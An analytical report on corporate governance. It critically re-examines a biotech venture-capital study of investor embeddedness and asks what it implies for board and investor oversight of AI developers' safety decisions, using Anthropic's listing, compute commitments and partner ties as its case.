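# Independent directors and corporate investors as checks on AI developers: what the biotech evidence predicts for safety oversight

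## The question and the terms needed to follow it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems depend on a few other companies for capital, computing power and access to customers, and often one partner provides all three. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, announced on 20 November that it had completed its stock-market listing, in which investors paid $83 each for 1.127 billion shares, about $93.5 billion in all. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic had already committed several times that sum, at least $475 billion, to future purchases of cloud computing. At least $389.9 billion of this is committed to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Anthropic must pay much of the total even if its customers use little, and many of those customers can cut their usage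 or leave at short notice.

The same partners also sell Anthropic's products. Cloud marketplaces, the online shops where cloud companies offer software to their clients, accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Citing a confidential draft of the prospectus, 龙 noted in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* that Amazon and Google are at once Anthropic's investors, suppliers, distributors and competitors. In that draft, Anthropic conceded that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest.

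Dependence of this kind does not show that anyone has compromised a safety decision, but it does make caution more expensive. A developer that holds a model back for more testing keeps paying for computers while its revenue is delayed, and it disappoints the companies it depends on most. Who, inside such a company or close to it, can still refuse on safety grounds? Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked much the same question in the week of the listing. Three years earlier, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than safety concerns, but the episode still shows that a board can hold a formal power and be unable to make its decision last.

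Some evidence that might help comes from biotech, a very different industry. *Optimal Embeddedness and Governance in Biotech Venture Capital Syndicates* (Hu and Oraiopoulos, 2025) reports that among 11,680 biotech start-ups, those whose first investors had a moderate amount of shared history and shared expertise were the most likely to be sold or listed on a stock market. Start-ups whose investors had too little or too much of either were less likely to reach those outcomes. The paper also reports that the disadvantage of having too much was smaller where a drug company's venture arm had invested or where the board was highly independent.

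The biotech result is relevant because AI developers already have independent directors and corporate investors, and close partners who have stopped challenging one another would be a worry there too. But an exit is a commercial outcome, and a start-up that sold itself to a drug maker counts as a success in these data whether or not its drug was safe. The result can therefore bear on safety oversight only if whatever harmed the exits would also harm safety decisions.

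### A syndicate and its board

Suppose a start-up with a promising heart drug needs $30 million for its first trials in patients. No venture fund wants to take that risk alone, so three of them, Alder, Birch and Cedar, put in $10 million each. They form a syndicate, a group of investors who fund the same start-up. Alder and Birch have invested together in six earlier companies, Alder and Cedar in three, and Birch and Cedar in none. Those nine earlier deals are the syndicate's prior ties, an average of three for each pair. If all three funds invest only in drug companies, the syndicate also has high expertise similarity.

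If Cedar were instead the investment arm of a large drug maker, its money would be corporate venture capital (CVC), which comes from an operating company rather than a fund. A fund wants to sell its stake at a profit within some years. The drug maker wants a profit too, but it also wants an early look at the science and perhaps a chance to buy the product. Hu and Oraiopoulos argue that corporate investors look further ahead, check the technology more thoroughly and challenge forecasts that a group of similar funds would accept, because they answer to their parent company's research or business-development committees.

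A strategic investor is any company that invests partly for business reasons such as supply, distribution or access to technology. Amazon and Google are strategic investors in Anthropic. A strategic investor may have no vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes strategic business partners as the main holders of a class of non-voting shares. Holders of those shares have to exert any influence by other means, such as contracts.

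The heart-drug company has a board of five. A board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the budget and the largest decisions, and is responsible for checking whether what management tells it is true, but it does not run the business from day to day. The founders hold two of the seats. A partner from Alder and a partner from Birch hold two more as investor directors, who owe their duty to the company but earn their living at their funds. The fifth member is the independent director, a cardiologist with no tie to the founders, the managers or the funds. Cedar has only an observer, who reads the board papers, attends meetings and may speak, but cannot vote and can usually be asked by the board to leave the room. Stokel-Walker notes that OpenAI's commercial board also has an observer without a vote, Paul Christiano, who is a director of the non-profit foundation that controls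 the company.

Then a handful of patients in the trial have abnormal liver readings, and the board has to decide whether to pause it. If the founders and investors split two against two, the cardiologist's vote decides. If all four agree and the cardiologist disagrees, the cardiologist loses four to one and can only argue, have the objection recorded in the minutes, or resign. The share of independent directors on a board is therefore a poor guide to their influence unless one also knows how the other directors are likely to vote.

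"Independent" has more than one meaning. Hu and Oraiopoulos counted directors as independent when their biographies showed no affiliation with founders or investors. Stock-exchange rules mainly concern ties to the company and its management, so a large shareholder's nominee can qualify. A director can meet both standards and still have got the seat because the chief executive recommended them.

### How trust between partners closes them off

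Embeddedness is the degree to which past dealings and relationships bind business partners to one another. The best-known account of its costs is Uzzi's *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks: The Paradox of Embeddedness* (1997), a study of New York clothing firms. The paradox is that close ties improve a firm's performance up to a threshold, beyond which they leave the firm exposed to outside shocks or cut off from information outside its circle.

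Uzzi had explained how this happens a year earlier in a companion paper on the same trade, *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations* (1996), which drew on 117 hours of interviews with 43 people at 23 clothing firms. The interviewees distinguished arm's-length dealings, in which the parties discussed only money, from what they called "special" or "close" relationships. The close relationships offered trust, detailed information that prices don't convey, and a habit of solving problems together. If a fabric turned out badly, a trusted partner might use it for a short jacket instead of a long one rather than refuse to pay. One manufacturer who was moving all production to Asia told his close contractors nine months ahead, even though the quality of their remaining work might suffer, but did not tell the others.

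The same habits can cause harm. Once two firms trust each other, they can exchange sensitive information, and because gathering information takes time, each looks for less of it elsewhere. As business concentrates on a few partners, hardly anyone in the network keeps a link to outsiders who might bring in something new. Uzzi cites research on Ruhr steelmakers and Swiss watchmakers in which closed networks were slow to recognise new processes. Obligation can also override judgement, as when a firm spends more on helping a friend than it can afford. Trust inclined people to interpret a partner's conduct favourably when the facts were ambiguous. This prevents many disputes over matters such as missing cloth, but it is perhaps the most worrying detail for safety, because early evidence of a hazard is usually ambiguous too.

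Uzzi checked the argument against trade-union records of who worked for whom among the city's makers of better dresses. Of 484 contractors, 125 failed during 1991. Contractors with close ties to their manufacturers were more likely to survive, but the effect reversed when the network around them became too closed. The records cover a short period, and Uzzi conceded that the numbers alone could not rule out the reverse, that sound firms attract close partners. The interviews make the proposed mechanism more believable, though they describe dressmakers trying to stay in business.

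The graph of such a relationship is an inverted U, in which success rises with closeness up to a turning point and then falls. Over-embeddedness means being past that point, where ties are so close that they reduce new information and dissent and harm results. Hu and Oraiopoulos say a governance feature "flattens" the curve when it makes the fall gentler.

The two lines of research measure closeness differently, which will matter for AI. Uzzi measured how concentrated a contractor's business was by squaring each manufacturer's share of it and adding the squares. A contractor that did 40%, 50% and 10% of its work for three manufacturers scored 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.42, and one that worked for a single manufacturer scored 1. Hu and Oraiopoulos counted earlier joint investments between the investors. An AI developer that buys nearly all its computing from four companies is deeply embedded in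 Uzzi's sense, even if those four have never invested together before.

### Blind spots and interests

Two things can go wrong on a board of close partners. One is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis described in the early 1970s after studying foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. Members of a close group can value agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. Doubters keep quiet, and the rest take their silence for consent. Some members, whom Janis called mindguards, take it upon themselves to keep unwelcome information from the group.

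The other is oversight capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. The idea comes from the economics of regulation, where George Stigler and others argued that industries often end up steering the agencies that regulate them.

Groupthink, or something close to it, could produce a unanimous vote to carry on despite the liver readings. The partners from Alder and Birch have seen such readings return to normal in three earlier drugs. Everyone at the meeting sincerely expects the same again, and the cardiologist, who is not a liver specialist, sees no reason to object. Capture could produce the same vote. In that case, the cardiologist recognises the pattern as dangerous but votes to carry on because Alder is negotiating to sell the company, a pause would sink the sale, and Alder has mentioned a seat on the board of its next start-up. An outsider who read the minutes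 would find a unanimous vote in both cases.

The two votes need different remedies. A memo from a liver specialist would probably change the first vote, but it would not change the second, because the person who might have objected already has the information it would contain. Changing the second vote requires changing who appoints the director, who pays the director and who can offer the director's next job.

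A safeguard against one failure can also fail to prevent the other. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake, which removes an obvious motive for capture. But the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought this could either help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. At OpenAI the worry is more clearly about interests. Many directors of the controlling foundation also sit on the board of the business, and Ellen Aprill, a tax-law scholar whom Stokel-Walker also interviewed, said that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

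Hu and Oraiopoulos mention vested interests in passing, but they attribute the harm of over-embeddedness mostly to blind spots, citing Janis. Their two remedies address blind spots. A drug maker's scientists may well notice what three similar funds have missed. That doesn't mean a corporate investor would help against capture, because an investor that also sells the developer its computing power might see a hazard clearly and still want the release.

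Company law can change which interests directors must consider. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for businesses that seek profit and also name a public purpose. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors of these companies must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors can therefore accept a loss for the sake of safety, but the law does not specify when they should, and this duty is much weaker than a requirement to stop unsafe development.

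The biotech result can guide people who have to judge such arrangements only if the study's numbers support the curve and the two remedies, so the report starts with the study. If the numbers do support them, the next question is how closely a syndicate of biotech funds resembles an AI developer and its partners. Only then is it worth testing the corporate investor, and after that the independent director, against a task that neither had in the biotech data, which is to hold back a product that everyone else wants to sell. The report then covers what outsiders can verify about whether a check works. It ends with external safety oversight, the review of a developer's safety decisions by people outside its management, and the terms of appointment, pay and access that would keep those people independent.

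## Checking what the biotech study shows

The claim that a corporate investor or an independent board reduces the harm of close ties comes from a single dissertation, which Hu and Oraiopoulos released in December 2025. Readers can check its main tables with a calculator, and the tables do not support the claim. In the model of whether a start-up exited at all, the harm from too much shared history is slightly larger when a corporate investor is present. The tables also leave it unclear whether too much shared history does any harm. Other research on venture capital gives some independent reason to think that it can, but the findings differ on when.

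### What Hu and Oraiopoulos measured

Hu and Oraiopoulos drew their sample from PitchBook, a commercial database of private investment deals. The sample covers 11,680 pharmaceutical and biotech start-ups in the United States, Canada and Europe that raised their first money from institutional venture investors between 2010 and 2024. By the end of 2024, 22% of them had exited.

The measure of shared history is the average number of earlier joint investments per pair of investors:

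average ties = earlier joint deals, added up over all pairs ÷ number of pairs

Average ties is the number of times two investors in a syndicate have invested together before, averaged over all pairs. A syndicate of n investors contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three funds backing a start-up form three pairs. If one pair has invested together four times before and the other two pairs once each, average ties is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2. Dividing by the number of pairs prevents a large syndicate from scoring high merely because it has more pairs.

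The average doesn't show how the ties are spread among investors. A syndicate of three funds scores 2 if each pair has done two earlier deals together, but it also scores 2 if two of the funds have done six deals together and the third is a stranger to both. The stranger would presumably be the most likely of these investors to speak up, yet the measure treats the two syndicates as equally close. The sample also includes start-ups with only one investor, for which the formula gives no value because there are no pairs.

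To measure expertise similarity, Hu and Oraiopoulos grouped the investors by field, squared each field's share of the syndicate and added the squares, as Uzzi did for contractors. Three biotech specialists score 1. Two biotech specialists and a general technology investor score (2/3)² + (1/3)², or about 0.56. The lowest possible score falls as the group grows, from 0.5 for two investors to 0.1 for ten. This accounts for some of the strong negative correlation (−0.63) that Hu and Oraiopoulos found between syndicate size and similarity, which they took to mean that larger groups bring in more varied expertise.

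AI agents built on language models collected much of the remaining data. They read Crunchbase, LinkedIn and investors' websites to identify what each investor specialised in, and directors' profiles to find degrees and affiliations. The agents coded a director as independent whenever they found no link to founders or investors, so they could miscode a director whose profile left out such a link. Hu and Oraiopoulos report no comparison of the agents' coding with a person's.

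By this standard, 17% of the directors on the average board were independent. The heart-drug company in the previous section, with one independent director out of five, would be slightly above average. At most a quarter of the boards were more than one-third independent, so the sample offers little evidence about boards with an independent majority.

The study's outcome measure is crude. It counts any listing or sale as an exit, whatever the price, and has no separate category for failure, so a bankrupt company and a thriving one that is still private both count as not having exited. Buchner, Helbing, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does the same investment team create value?* that exits and their timing are an unreliable guide to the value investors create, and that researchers need to know what the company was worth at the exit.

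### How good the evidence for the curve is

Hu and Oraiopoulos relied mainly on two statistical models. One, a logit model, relates a start-up's characteristics to its odds of having exited by the end of 2024. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 22% chance means odds of 0.28. The model uses the logarithm of the odds. A small change in log-odds is close to a percentage change in the odds, so a fall of 0.01 in log-odds means odds about 1% lower.

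A Cox model also uses the timing of exits. It relates the same characteristics to the hazard, which is the rate at which start-ups that haven't yet exited do so. This treats recent start-ups more fairly, because a company that raised its first money in 2023 has had little time to exit, and the model counts it only for the period it was observed.

To let the effect of shared history rise and then fall, both models include average ties and its square. The contribution to the log-odds, or to the logarithm of the hazard, is

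b₁x + b₂x²

where x is average ties, measured from the sample average. If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, the curve is an inverted U with its turning point at −b₁/(2b₂). In the simplest logit model b₁ is 0.5124 and b₂ is −0.8745, which puts the turning point at about 0.293. The largest value of x in the sample is 0.418 and the smallest is −0.442, so most of the curve is on the rising side.

The penalty for too few ties is therefore much larger than the penalty for too many. With the almost identical coefficients from the last logit model, a start-up with the fewest ties is 0.467 below the turning point in log-odds, and one with the most ties is only 0.015 below it. If a start-up at the turning point had a 22% chance of exiting, the one with the fewest ties would have about a 15% chance and the one with the most would have 21.7%. The corporate investor and the independent directors are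 supposed to soften the penalty for too many ties, which is about a quarter of a percentage point. Taken at face value, the study is mostly evidence that investors who barely know one another do badly.

It's also hard to say how much history is too much. Hu and Oraiopoulos describe average ties as a proportion between 0 and 1, but their formula produces a count, which was 2 in the example above and could be 20. They do not explain how they converted the count to a proportion. They advise fund managers to bring in a newcomer before a syndicate passes the turning point, but a manager could not work out from the dissertation how many earlier deals that is.

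The results have a more serious problem when expertise similarity is added to the logit model. The printed b₂ is −0.8744, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.671 to −0.304. The estimate should be in the middle of its interval, but it is outside it. The printed b₁ is 0.5014, near the bottom of its interval, which runs from 0.494 to 1.302. The midpoints of the intervals are −0.487 for b₂ and 0.898 for b₁, and the printed test statistics fit these midpoints rather than the printed coefficients. If the midpoints are right, the turning point is at 0.92, more than twice the largest value in the sample. Exits would then become more likely with every additional tie, and no start-up in the data would be over-embedded.

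The matching Cox model has the same fault. The coefficient on squared ties is given as −3.912, which lies outside its reported interval of −2.475 to −0.572. Using the interval's midpoint instead moves the turning point from 0.31 to 0.79. The tables don't show which figures are wrong. A copying error is possible, and the coefficients for similarity in the logit model are consistent with their intervals. But whether the curve for shared history ever comes down depends on which figures are correct.

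The fall is uncertain even with the printed coefficients. Hu and Oraiopoulos planned to confirm it with Lind and Mehlum's test, which checks whether a curve is still clearly falling at the edge of the data, but they report no result. The published figures allow a rough version of the test. At the largest value of average ties, the slope is about −0.23, with a standard error of about 0.22 if the errors in the two coefficients are unrelated. The slope is barely larger in size than its standard error, so the true slope could easily be zero.

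The description of the sample doesn't help, because its figures are inconsistent. Hu and Oraiopoulos give average ties a standard deviation of 0.0132, but they put a quarter of the start-ups at −0.145 or below and another quarter at 0.215 or above, which implies a standard deviation of at least 0.129. A misplaced decimal point would explain this discrepancy but not the one for similarity, where the printed standard deviation is 0.0144 and the quartiles imply at least 0.196.

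The discrepancy matters because it affects how many start-ups could have been past the turning point. If the quartiles are right, fewer than a quarter were. If the standard deviation is right, the turning point is almost 22 standard deviations above the average. A general inequality (Cantelli's) then allows at most 24 of the 11,680 start-ups beyond it, so all the data on the falling side of the curve would come from those few companies.

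Hu and Oraiopoulos also split exits into stock-market listings and sales, again using one model of whether a start-up exited and another of when. They describe the curve as robust in both, which is too generous:

- For listings, the turning point for shared history is at 0.39 in the first model. In the timing model it is at 0.45, which is beyond the largest value in the sample.
- For sales, the first model finds no statistically significant effect of shared history at all, although the timing model does.
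- In the timing model, the turning points for similarity are at 2.8 for listings and 4.1 for sales, while the largest value in the sample is about 0.41. Over the range that exists, more similarity simply goes with more exits. Hu and Oraiopoulos acknowledge this for sales but not for listings.

### Whether either check flattens the curve

To test the two remedies, Hu and Oraiopoulos added interaction terms, which let the curve differ between start-ups with and without a corporate investor, and between boards with more and fewer independent directors. For a start-up with a corporate investor, the contribution of shared history becomes

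(b₁ + c₁)x + (b₂ + c₂)x²

Only the coefficient on x² determines how sharply the curve bends. In an inverted U it is negative, and a more negative value means a sharper bend. To flatten the curve, c₂ must be positive, which brings that coefficient closer to zero. Every such interaction in the dissertation is negative, for both corporate investors and independent directors, for both shared history and similarity, and in both the logit and Cox models. Hu and Oraiopoulos took the negative signs as confirmation.

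Earlier studies had difficulty here too. *Thinking about U* (Haans, Pieters and He, 2016) reviewed 110 articles on U-shaped and inverted U-shaped relationships in a leading strategy journal. It found that common faults included incorrect testing and confusion between two types of moderation, in which one factor changes the effect of another. A moderator can move the curve's turning point left or right, or it can change how sharply the curve bends. A corporate investor might do either, and evidence that it does one does not show that it does the other.

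A sharper curve could in principle still mean less damage if its turning point moved far enough to the right, because fewer start-ups would get past it. The damage in practice depends on how far the curve drops between its turning point and the largest value of x in the sample. That drop equals the size of the coefficient on x² multiplied by the squared distance between those two points.

With a corporate investor, the log-odds of an exit peak at a lower level of shared history and fall more than twice as far afterwards. Without one, the logit coefficients on shared history and its square are 0.5043 and −0.8774. The peak is then at 0.287, and the drop from there to 0.418 is 0.8774 × (0.418 − 0.287)², or about 0.015. Adding the interactions for a corporate investor, 0.2413 and −0.5610, gives coefficients of 0.7456 and −1.4384, which moves the peak to 0.259 and increases the drop to about 0.036.

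The table repeats this for the other combinations. Its figures are this report's own calculations from Hu and Oraiopoulos's published coefficients and do not appear in their paper. Because board independence is measured as a fraction, the last column uses a board that is 80% independent, the highest level in their summary of the sample.

| Drop after the turning point | Average board, no corporate investor | Average board, corporate investor | 80% independent board, no corporate investor |
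|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared history, logit (log-odds) | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.023 |
| Shared history, Cox (log-hazard) | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.042 |
| Expertise similarity, logit (log-odds) | 0.040 | 0.053 | 0.047 |
| Expertise similarity, Cox (log-hazard) | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Both remedies make the drop larger in the logit model and slightly smaller in the Cox model, where the turning point moves far enough to the right to more than offset the sharper bend. The largest reduction in the drop from either remedy is 0.008, which raises the hazard for the closest syndicate in the sample by less than 1%. A more typical change in the board has almost no effect. Raising independence by one standard deviation, from 17% to about 32% of directors, changes the drop for shared history from 0.015 to 0.017 in the logit model and from 0.050 to 0.048 in the Cox model.

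The Cox and logit models give conflicting results on whether a very close syndicate does better with a corporate investor than without one. A defender of the claim could argue that this comparison is what matters, whatever the shape of the curve. The Cox model offers some support, since start-ups with a corporate investor have a hazard of exiting about 9% higher than others at average shared history, rising to about 16% higher at the maximum. In the logit model, however, their odds of exiting are about 11% lower at average shared history and almost the same, about 10% lower, at the maximum.

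If the minus signs on the interactions with the squared terms were reporting errors, the logit curve for shared history would have no declining section within the range of the data, and the claim would hold. That seems unlikely, because the minus sign appears in every row and the text discusses the negative values as the expected result. An error of interpretation seems more likely. Still, some of the printed coefficients fall outside their own confidence intervals, so corrected tables could look quite different.

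Board gender diversity is the only remedy for which Hu and Oraiopoulos found no statistically significant interaction in either model. They had expected boards with more women to be less prone to groupthink, and they suggest that demographic variety alone may not be enough to offset the drawbacks of a close syndicate. The estimates had the same signs as those for independent directors and corporate investors but were smaller. The significant interactions correspond to a sharper fall, so they don't show that independence protects a company and gender diversity does not.

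### Problems that a corrected table would leave

The statistical evidence for the interactions is also weak. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true value were zero, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The sixteen interactions for corporate investors and independent directors in the two models have p-values between 0.020 and 0.079, and five are not significant. Hu and Oraiopoulos also tested the four corporate-investor interactions in the logit model together and got a p-value of 0.042, but a joint test shows only that the terms improve the model's fit, not whether the curve became flatter or steeper.

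It is also unclear which investors Hu and Oraiopoulos counted as corporate, because they give three definitions. In their description of the method, a start-up qualifies if any member of its syndicate is the venture unit of a drug company. In their table of variables, it qualifies if PitchBook classes any of its investors as corporate venture capital, which would include the venture arm of a software company. In their results, it qualifies only if its lead investor is corporate. These definitions test different ideas, because a software company's investment team probably lacks a drug maker's scientific knowledge, and a minor investor is less likely to be heard than the lead.

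No one assigned corporate investors or independent directors to start-ups at random. Hu and Oraiopoulos adjusted for the start-up's age, stage and field, the size of the syndicate and the reputation of its lead investor, but a drug maker knows things about a company that no database records. It may invest in a start-up because it already hopes to buy it, and if it later does buy it, the sale counts as an exit. Promising companies may also find it easier to recruit distinguished outsiders to their boards. In either case, start-ups with a corporate investor or an independent director would succeed more often even if the investor or director did nothing to help.

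The study's largest gap is that its data don't measure groupthink. Hu and Oraiopoulos had no record of who objected at a meeting, what information the directors saw or whether anyone changed their mind. They say that the fraction of independent directors is a blunt measure and that board minutes would allow a better test. Groupthink is their explanation for a dip in exits that could have other causes. Longtime partners might pick worse companies because they enjoy working together, or they might settle for a modest return. Conflicts of interest could also produce the dip.

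### What other research says about close investors

Research outside this dissertation also supports the idea that shared history first helps and then harms. Bellavitis, Rietveld and Filatotchev (2020), in *The effects of prior co-investments on the performance of venture capitalist syndicates*, studied 4,550 American start-ups that received syndicated investments between 1980 and 2017. They also found an inverted U, with the likelihood of a listing or sale rising and then falling as the number of earlier joint investments increased. In their data, the relationship varied with risks specific to the start-up and to the investing partners, so the result supports the curve but not either remedy.

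Wang, Pahnke and McDonald (2022), in *The Past Is Prologue?*, looked for the same inverted U in a larger sample and did not find it. They followed 10,879 American start-ups in many industries whose first round, between 1982 and 2014, involved more than one venture investor. Their measure of shared history gives a past deal more weight if fewer investors took part. Two funds that had shared one deal with five other investors and another with two others would score 1/6 + 1/3, or 0.5. Adding a squared term did not significantly improve their models of either sales or listings. Buchner and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence for an inverted U, so summaries of this literature can make it seem more unanimous than it is.

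Wang and colleagues found instead that the direction of the effect depended on the kind of exit. An increase of one standard deviation in shared history raised the hazard of a sale by about 6%. A decrease of the same size raised the hazard of a listing by 37% but more than doubled the hazard of failure. They suggest that a sale needs the approval of a few specialists, which suits investors who already think alike, while a listing has to appeal to a wide range of people and benefits from more varied advice. They did more than Hu and Oraiopoulos to account for the possibility that certain investors simply choose certain companies, although no statistical correction can rule it out.

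In their biotech study, Hu and Oraiopoulos concluded that listings require deeper shared history than sales, which is close to the opposite of what Wang and colleagues reported. Biotech may be different, since a company can list years before it has a product and investors may need to trust one another for longer. But the study's main models also treat a listing and a sale as the same outcome. If shared history helps with one and hinders the other, the curve for the combined outcome can bend even without over-embeddedness. The finding about failure also matters, because investors with no shared history produced more of both the biggest successes and the collapses. Whether that lack of history was good therefore depends on how bad one considers a collapse.

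Two other studies each find a clear effect, but in opposite directions. Du and Hellmann (2019), in *Getting Tired of Your Friends*, found that deeper relationships of the 50 leading American venture firms led to worse exits, especially for deals made when the market was hot. Christopoulos, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna (2020), in *Syndication networks and company survival*, found that strong ties among investors in Europe were associated with success.

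Other evidence from biotech suggests that connections help. Brinster and Tykvová (2021), in *Connected VCs and strategic alliances*, examined 1,073 alliances that American biotech companies formed between 2004 and 2019. Companies were more likely to become partners if their investors had invested together before, after allowing for investors with similar interests and for the size of their networks. Such alliances were also associated with a better chance of a stock-market listing. These ties connect the investors of two different companies rather than investors within one syndicate, so the result does not contradict an inverted U. But a company that replaced its well-connected investors with strangers might lose that advantage in forming alliances.

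Hu and Oraiopoulos cite a well-known 2007 study by Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Lu to warn that too much embeddedness leads to insularity. But Brinster and Tykvová take it as evidence that companies with better-connected investors perform substantially better. Having many connections is different from working repeatedly with the same few partners, so a study of one can't substitute for a study of the other.

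The most detailed evidence on similarity concerns people rather than firms. *The Cost of Friendship* (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2012) uses the biographies of 3,510 venture capitalists who invested in 11,895 companies between 1975 and 2003. It compares pairs with similar ability, judged by degrees from top universities, with pairs who shared a personal background. The first partner with a top degree raised the chance of success, defined as a stock-market listing, by 9%, and the second raised it by a further 11%. But the chance of success was 18% lower if the two had once worked for the same employer, 22% lower if they had attended the same undergraduate school and 25% lower if they belonged to the same ethnic minority.

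Similarity between two investors may help a company if both are good at judging drug trials, but perhaps not if they were at college together. The biotech measure records only whether investors specialise in the same field, which is closer to shared competence than to friendship, so it might miss the kind of similarity that does the most harm. Gompers and colleagues also found that pairs with more in common personally did more deals together. Some of the harm that other researchers attribute to repeated dealings could therefore come from friendships between investors, which a rule limiting how often two firms invest together would not remove.

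Their study comes closest to an explanation based on judgement. Friends did choose slightly less promising companies, but this accounted for little of the difference. In the journal version, Gompers and colleagues (2016) attribute most of it to poor decisions after the investment, and find the harm greatest in young companies. Venture investors usually sit on the boards of young companies, so the result is compatible with the idea that directors who are too alike govern badly. This is an inference, because the researchers observed who invested and what happened to the company, but not how the directors argued.

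Another explanation would make this research harder to apply to safety. Buchner and colleagues used worldwide data on investment returns from 1985 to 2017 and found that investors who kept working with the same partners earned fewer high returns and more stagnant ones, especially in recessions. They argue that trust makes long-standing partners cautious, so they prefer safe and familiar companies, watch them less closely and miss the rare large success. If so, over-embedded investors take too few commercial risks, which would lead to fewer exits. The fear about a close group deciding whether to release a dangerous product is nearly the opposite, that it will take too many risks, although inattention would be a worry there too.

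The research that bears most directly on a decision to stop is Guler (2007), *Throwing good money after bad?*, which studied why venture capitalists avoid ending unsuccessful investments despite having the experience and incentive to end them. As a company went through more rounds of funding, its expected return declined, yet its investors became less likely to pull out. Guler traced this to political and institutional pressures on the decision-makers. A director who wants to halt a drug trial would probably face similar pressures, but exits are a poor measure of whether independent directors resist them. In the data that Hu and Oraiopoulos used, a board that abandoned an unsafe drug and so lost its only chance of a sale would count as a failure.

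## Comparing a biotech syndicate with an AI developer's partnerships

Even if the biotech study's curve were sound, nobody could place an AI developer on it. Hu and Oraiopoulos counted how often a start-up's investors had funded other companies together. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their partners mainly through contracts for computing, credit and sales, which don't tie the partners to one another. The study also counts a stock-market listing as a success regardless of the company's safety record, so its results don't show how ties between investors affect safety. Its explanation, that close partners stop raising objections and stop listening to them, might still apply to AI developers.

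### How to map a developer's ties

A list of shareholders leaves out most of what connects a developer to its partners. A more useful map takes one type of tie at a time:

- Equity: who owns shares, or loans that convert into shares, and what they are worth.
- Computing supply: how much capacity the developer must buy, for how long, and on what grounds it can leave.
- Supplier credit: which suppliers lend the developer money, and what it must achieve before it can draw the loan.
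- Distribution: which partners sell the developer's models or build them into their own products.
- Revenue sharing: which partners receive a percentage of the developer's sales.
- Shared staff: engineers who work in joint teams, and people from one company who attend the other's board meetings.

The effect of each tie on safety depends mainly on what would happen to it if the developer held back a new model for three months. A minimum purchase would still be due, while a loan that depends on revenue might be delayed or reduced. Shares might fall in price, but the developer wouldn't owe anyone anything as a result.

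Anyone mapping an AI developer's partnerships has to read the partners' filings as well as the developer's. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings from that year and found eighteen ties, only four of which both sides named. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company, but the commitment appears only in Akamai's filings. Alphabet, Google's parent, calls its counterparty "a private company". The prospectus's related-party sections don't help much, because they cover holders of voting shares, and the suppliers' shares have no vote.

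### Anthropic's ties

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, from the final prospectus, that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the listing. Both percentages are slightly too high because they leave out the extra shares that the underwriters bought. The investors' agreements cap Amazon at 12% and Google at 14.99%, but according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), each investor can waive its own cap.

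Seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares when the listing closed, paying the same $83 a share as the public. Anthropic names them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. Google paid about $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, so the other four paid roughly $12.5 billion in total. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

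Amazon did not take part in that sale. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon had invested about $8 billion in instalments from 2023. It added more in 2026, and by the end of September it valued its investment at $238.7 billion. That is more than twice the $110 billion Anthropic has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud, so Amazon now has more at stake in Anthropic's value as a company than in its business as a customer.

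Anthropic's largest supply contracts are with three big cloud companies. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts its minimum spending at $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end a contract only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, though it can also cancel undelivered parts of the Microsoft deal. Spread evenly over the contracts' terms, the minimums come to about $34 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, of which it spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure.

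The deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is less binding. Anthropic could spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

Supplier credit is the least familiar of these ties. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic cannot draw the credit as cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, rising to 13% during what the contract calls a breach period, with interest added to the debt each quarter. At the normal rate, $100 million of rent deferred this way grows to about $109.3 million after a year.

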